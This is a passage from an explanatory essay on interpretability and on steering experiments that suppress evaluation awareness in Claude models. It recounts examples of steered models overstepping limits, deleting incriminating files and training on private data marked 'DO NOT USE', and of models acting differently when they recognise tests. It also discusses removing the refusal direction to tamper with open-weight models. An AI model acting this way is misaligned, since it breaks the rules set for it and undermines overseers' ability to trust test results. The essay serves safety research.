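| Some of its ability to reason | Little, because in real use it would reason normally |

All four could produce the same 8%, but only the first makes it a warning about how the model would behave outside tests.

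The random features are good evidence against the explanation that steering simply disrupted the model. But they were a better control for some vectors than for others, because Anthropic gave them the same size as the ten chosen features, while the four vectors from pairs of prompts varied in size. According to Nanda and colleagues, the most effective vector was one of those four. The researchers also set the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effects that didn't seriously damage the text.

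In one example, steering led the model to delete incriminating files without discussing the decision, although it usually reasons aloud when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action, or that its reasoning may have worsened. In another example, the steered model trained a classifier on private data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules, so steering had not stopped it from understanding the situation.

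Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the vectors contained ethical restraint, because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule this out. Nanda and colleagues also doubt that ethical restraint explains the result, but they consider it an important alternative to check. One way to check would be to steer the model while it makes ethical decisions in ordinary conversations, where it has no reason to suspect a test. If steering made it behave worse there too, the vectors probably affect more than evaluation awareness.

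It is also unclear how well each vector removes evaluation awareness. All 14 significantly reduced how often the model said it was being tested, but some had no effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that some vectors may affect only whether the model mentions a test, while others may affect whether it recognises one. It found one case in which steering changed the model's behaviour even though the model had not mentioned a test. Anthropic regards this as suggestive evidence of unspoken awareness, but steering could also have changed the behaviour by removing suspicion, restraint or reasoning ability.

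A model with known behaviour would make these explanations easier to separate. Nanda and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained an open-source model on artificial documents to study evaluation awareness. Researchers who train a model to act differently in tests know how it should act outside them, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or some other misbehaviour. This wouldn't prove that the method works on a model that developed evaluation awareness by itself.

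### Results from later models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a February 2026 review of that model's system card, quotes the card's finding that steering modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions and attempts at misuse, but had little effect on other evaluations.

Anthropic gives two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than tests suggest. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check in real use. Mowshowitz says the second hypothesis shouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could, for example, steer the model with the vector during real attempts at misuse. If it became more cooperative even though nobody was testing it, the vector would be affecting its ability to recognise misuse.

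*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, describes a similar pattern. Steering made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information, but still called the overall effect modest.

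These results are reassuring only if steering removed most of the model's evaluation awareness. According to Mowshowitz, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 said it was being tested but could leave its unspoken awareness largely intact. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also points out that most of the grading models belong to the same family as the tested model, so they may share its assumptions.

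Steering could itself become a clue that a model is being tested. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of these interventions, including ones with concepts left out of training, and raised no false alarms. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time. These models were trained for the task, and detecting a vector didn't help them resist it. Still, evaluators can't assume that steering will always go undetected.

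### Does understanding models make them safer?

Barez and colleagues organise their survey around this question. They see a need for mechanistic work because safety training and adversarial testing with prompts are not robust to failures such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. But they are unsure whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for addressing such failures. They present mechanistic interpretability as one method among many and list when it is necessary as an open problem in the field.

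They also warn that it could make matters worse. A partial or mistaken explanation can give developers false confidence, and a method that works in the laboratory can fail once a model is in use. Money and time spent on explanations are not available for other safety work. Attackers can also exploit knowledge of a model's internals.

An explanation of refusal can help both safety researchers and attackers. Nanda and colleagues suggest testing a claim about the refusal direction by removing it and seeing whether the model complies, but removing it is also a way to tamper with an open-weight model. The explanation may add little to what attackers can already do, since fine-tuning defeated the safeguards of every model in *TamperBench* without using an explanation of their internals. It could help attackers more if developers found defences against fine-tuning that still had an internal weak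 point.

### Which safety claims need an explanation?

Developers can rely on an intervention without explaining it if they can directly observe everything they care about, but they need an explanation to draw conclusions about anything they haven't observed.

| Claim | Is a successful intervention enough? | What else the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A small internal change can make this model misbehave | Yes | Nothing about the mechanism |
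| Steering reduces an unwanted behaviour in a product | Often | Its side effects, from tests on the kinds of request the product receives |
| The model would misbehave at this rate if it didn't recognise the test | No | What the steering removed, and how completely |
| A safeguard will also work in the next model | No | Why it works, and whether the reason still applies |
| The model has no hidden goal | No | That the search would have found one |

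Nanda and colleagues are right that the first two claims don't require deep understanding. Anthropic's experiment was valuable even without an explanation, because it showed that a perfect score on a safety test could hide a weakness. The third claim requires more understanding, but not the complete account that Gao wants. Researchers would need to know what the vector represents and which other decisions it affects, but they could learn this without tracing every step from the prompt to the answer. They might learn some of it from experiments on behaviour alone.

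Gao's argument is strongest for the last two claims, which concern models and situations that nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a claim of this kind when it argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Steering can reduce that uncertainty, but if it fails to bring out misbehaviour, the researchers may only have chosen the wrong vector.

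A partial explanation leaves gaps too. In his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other methods. That would miss about a fifth of them (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Identifying 81% would be very useful for finding problems but may not be enough to show that there are none, especially if the model has learnt to keep a hidden goal out of the part that researchers can read.
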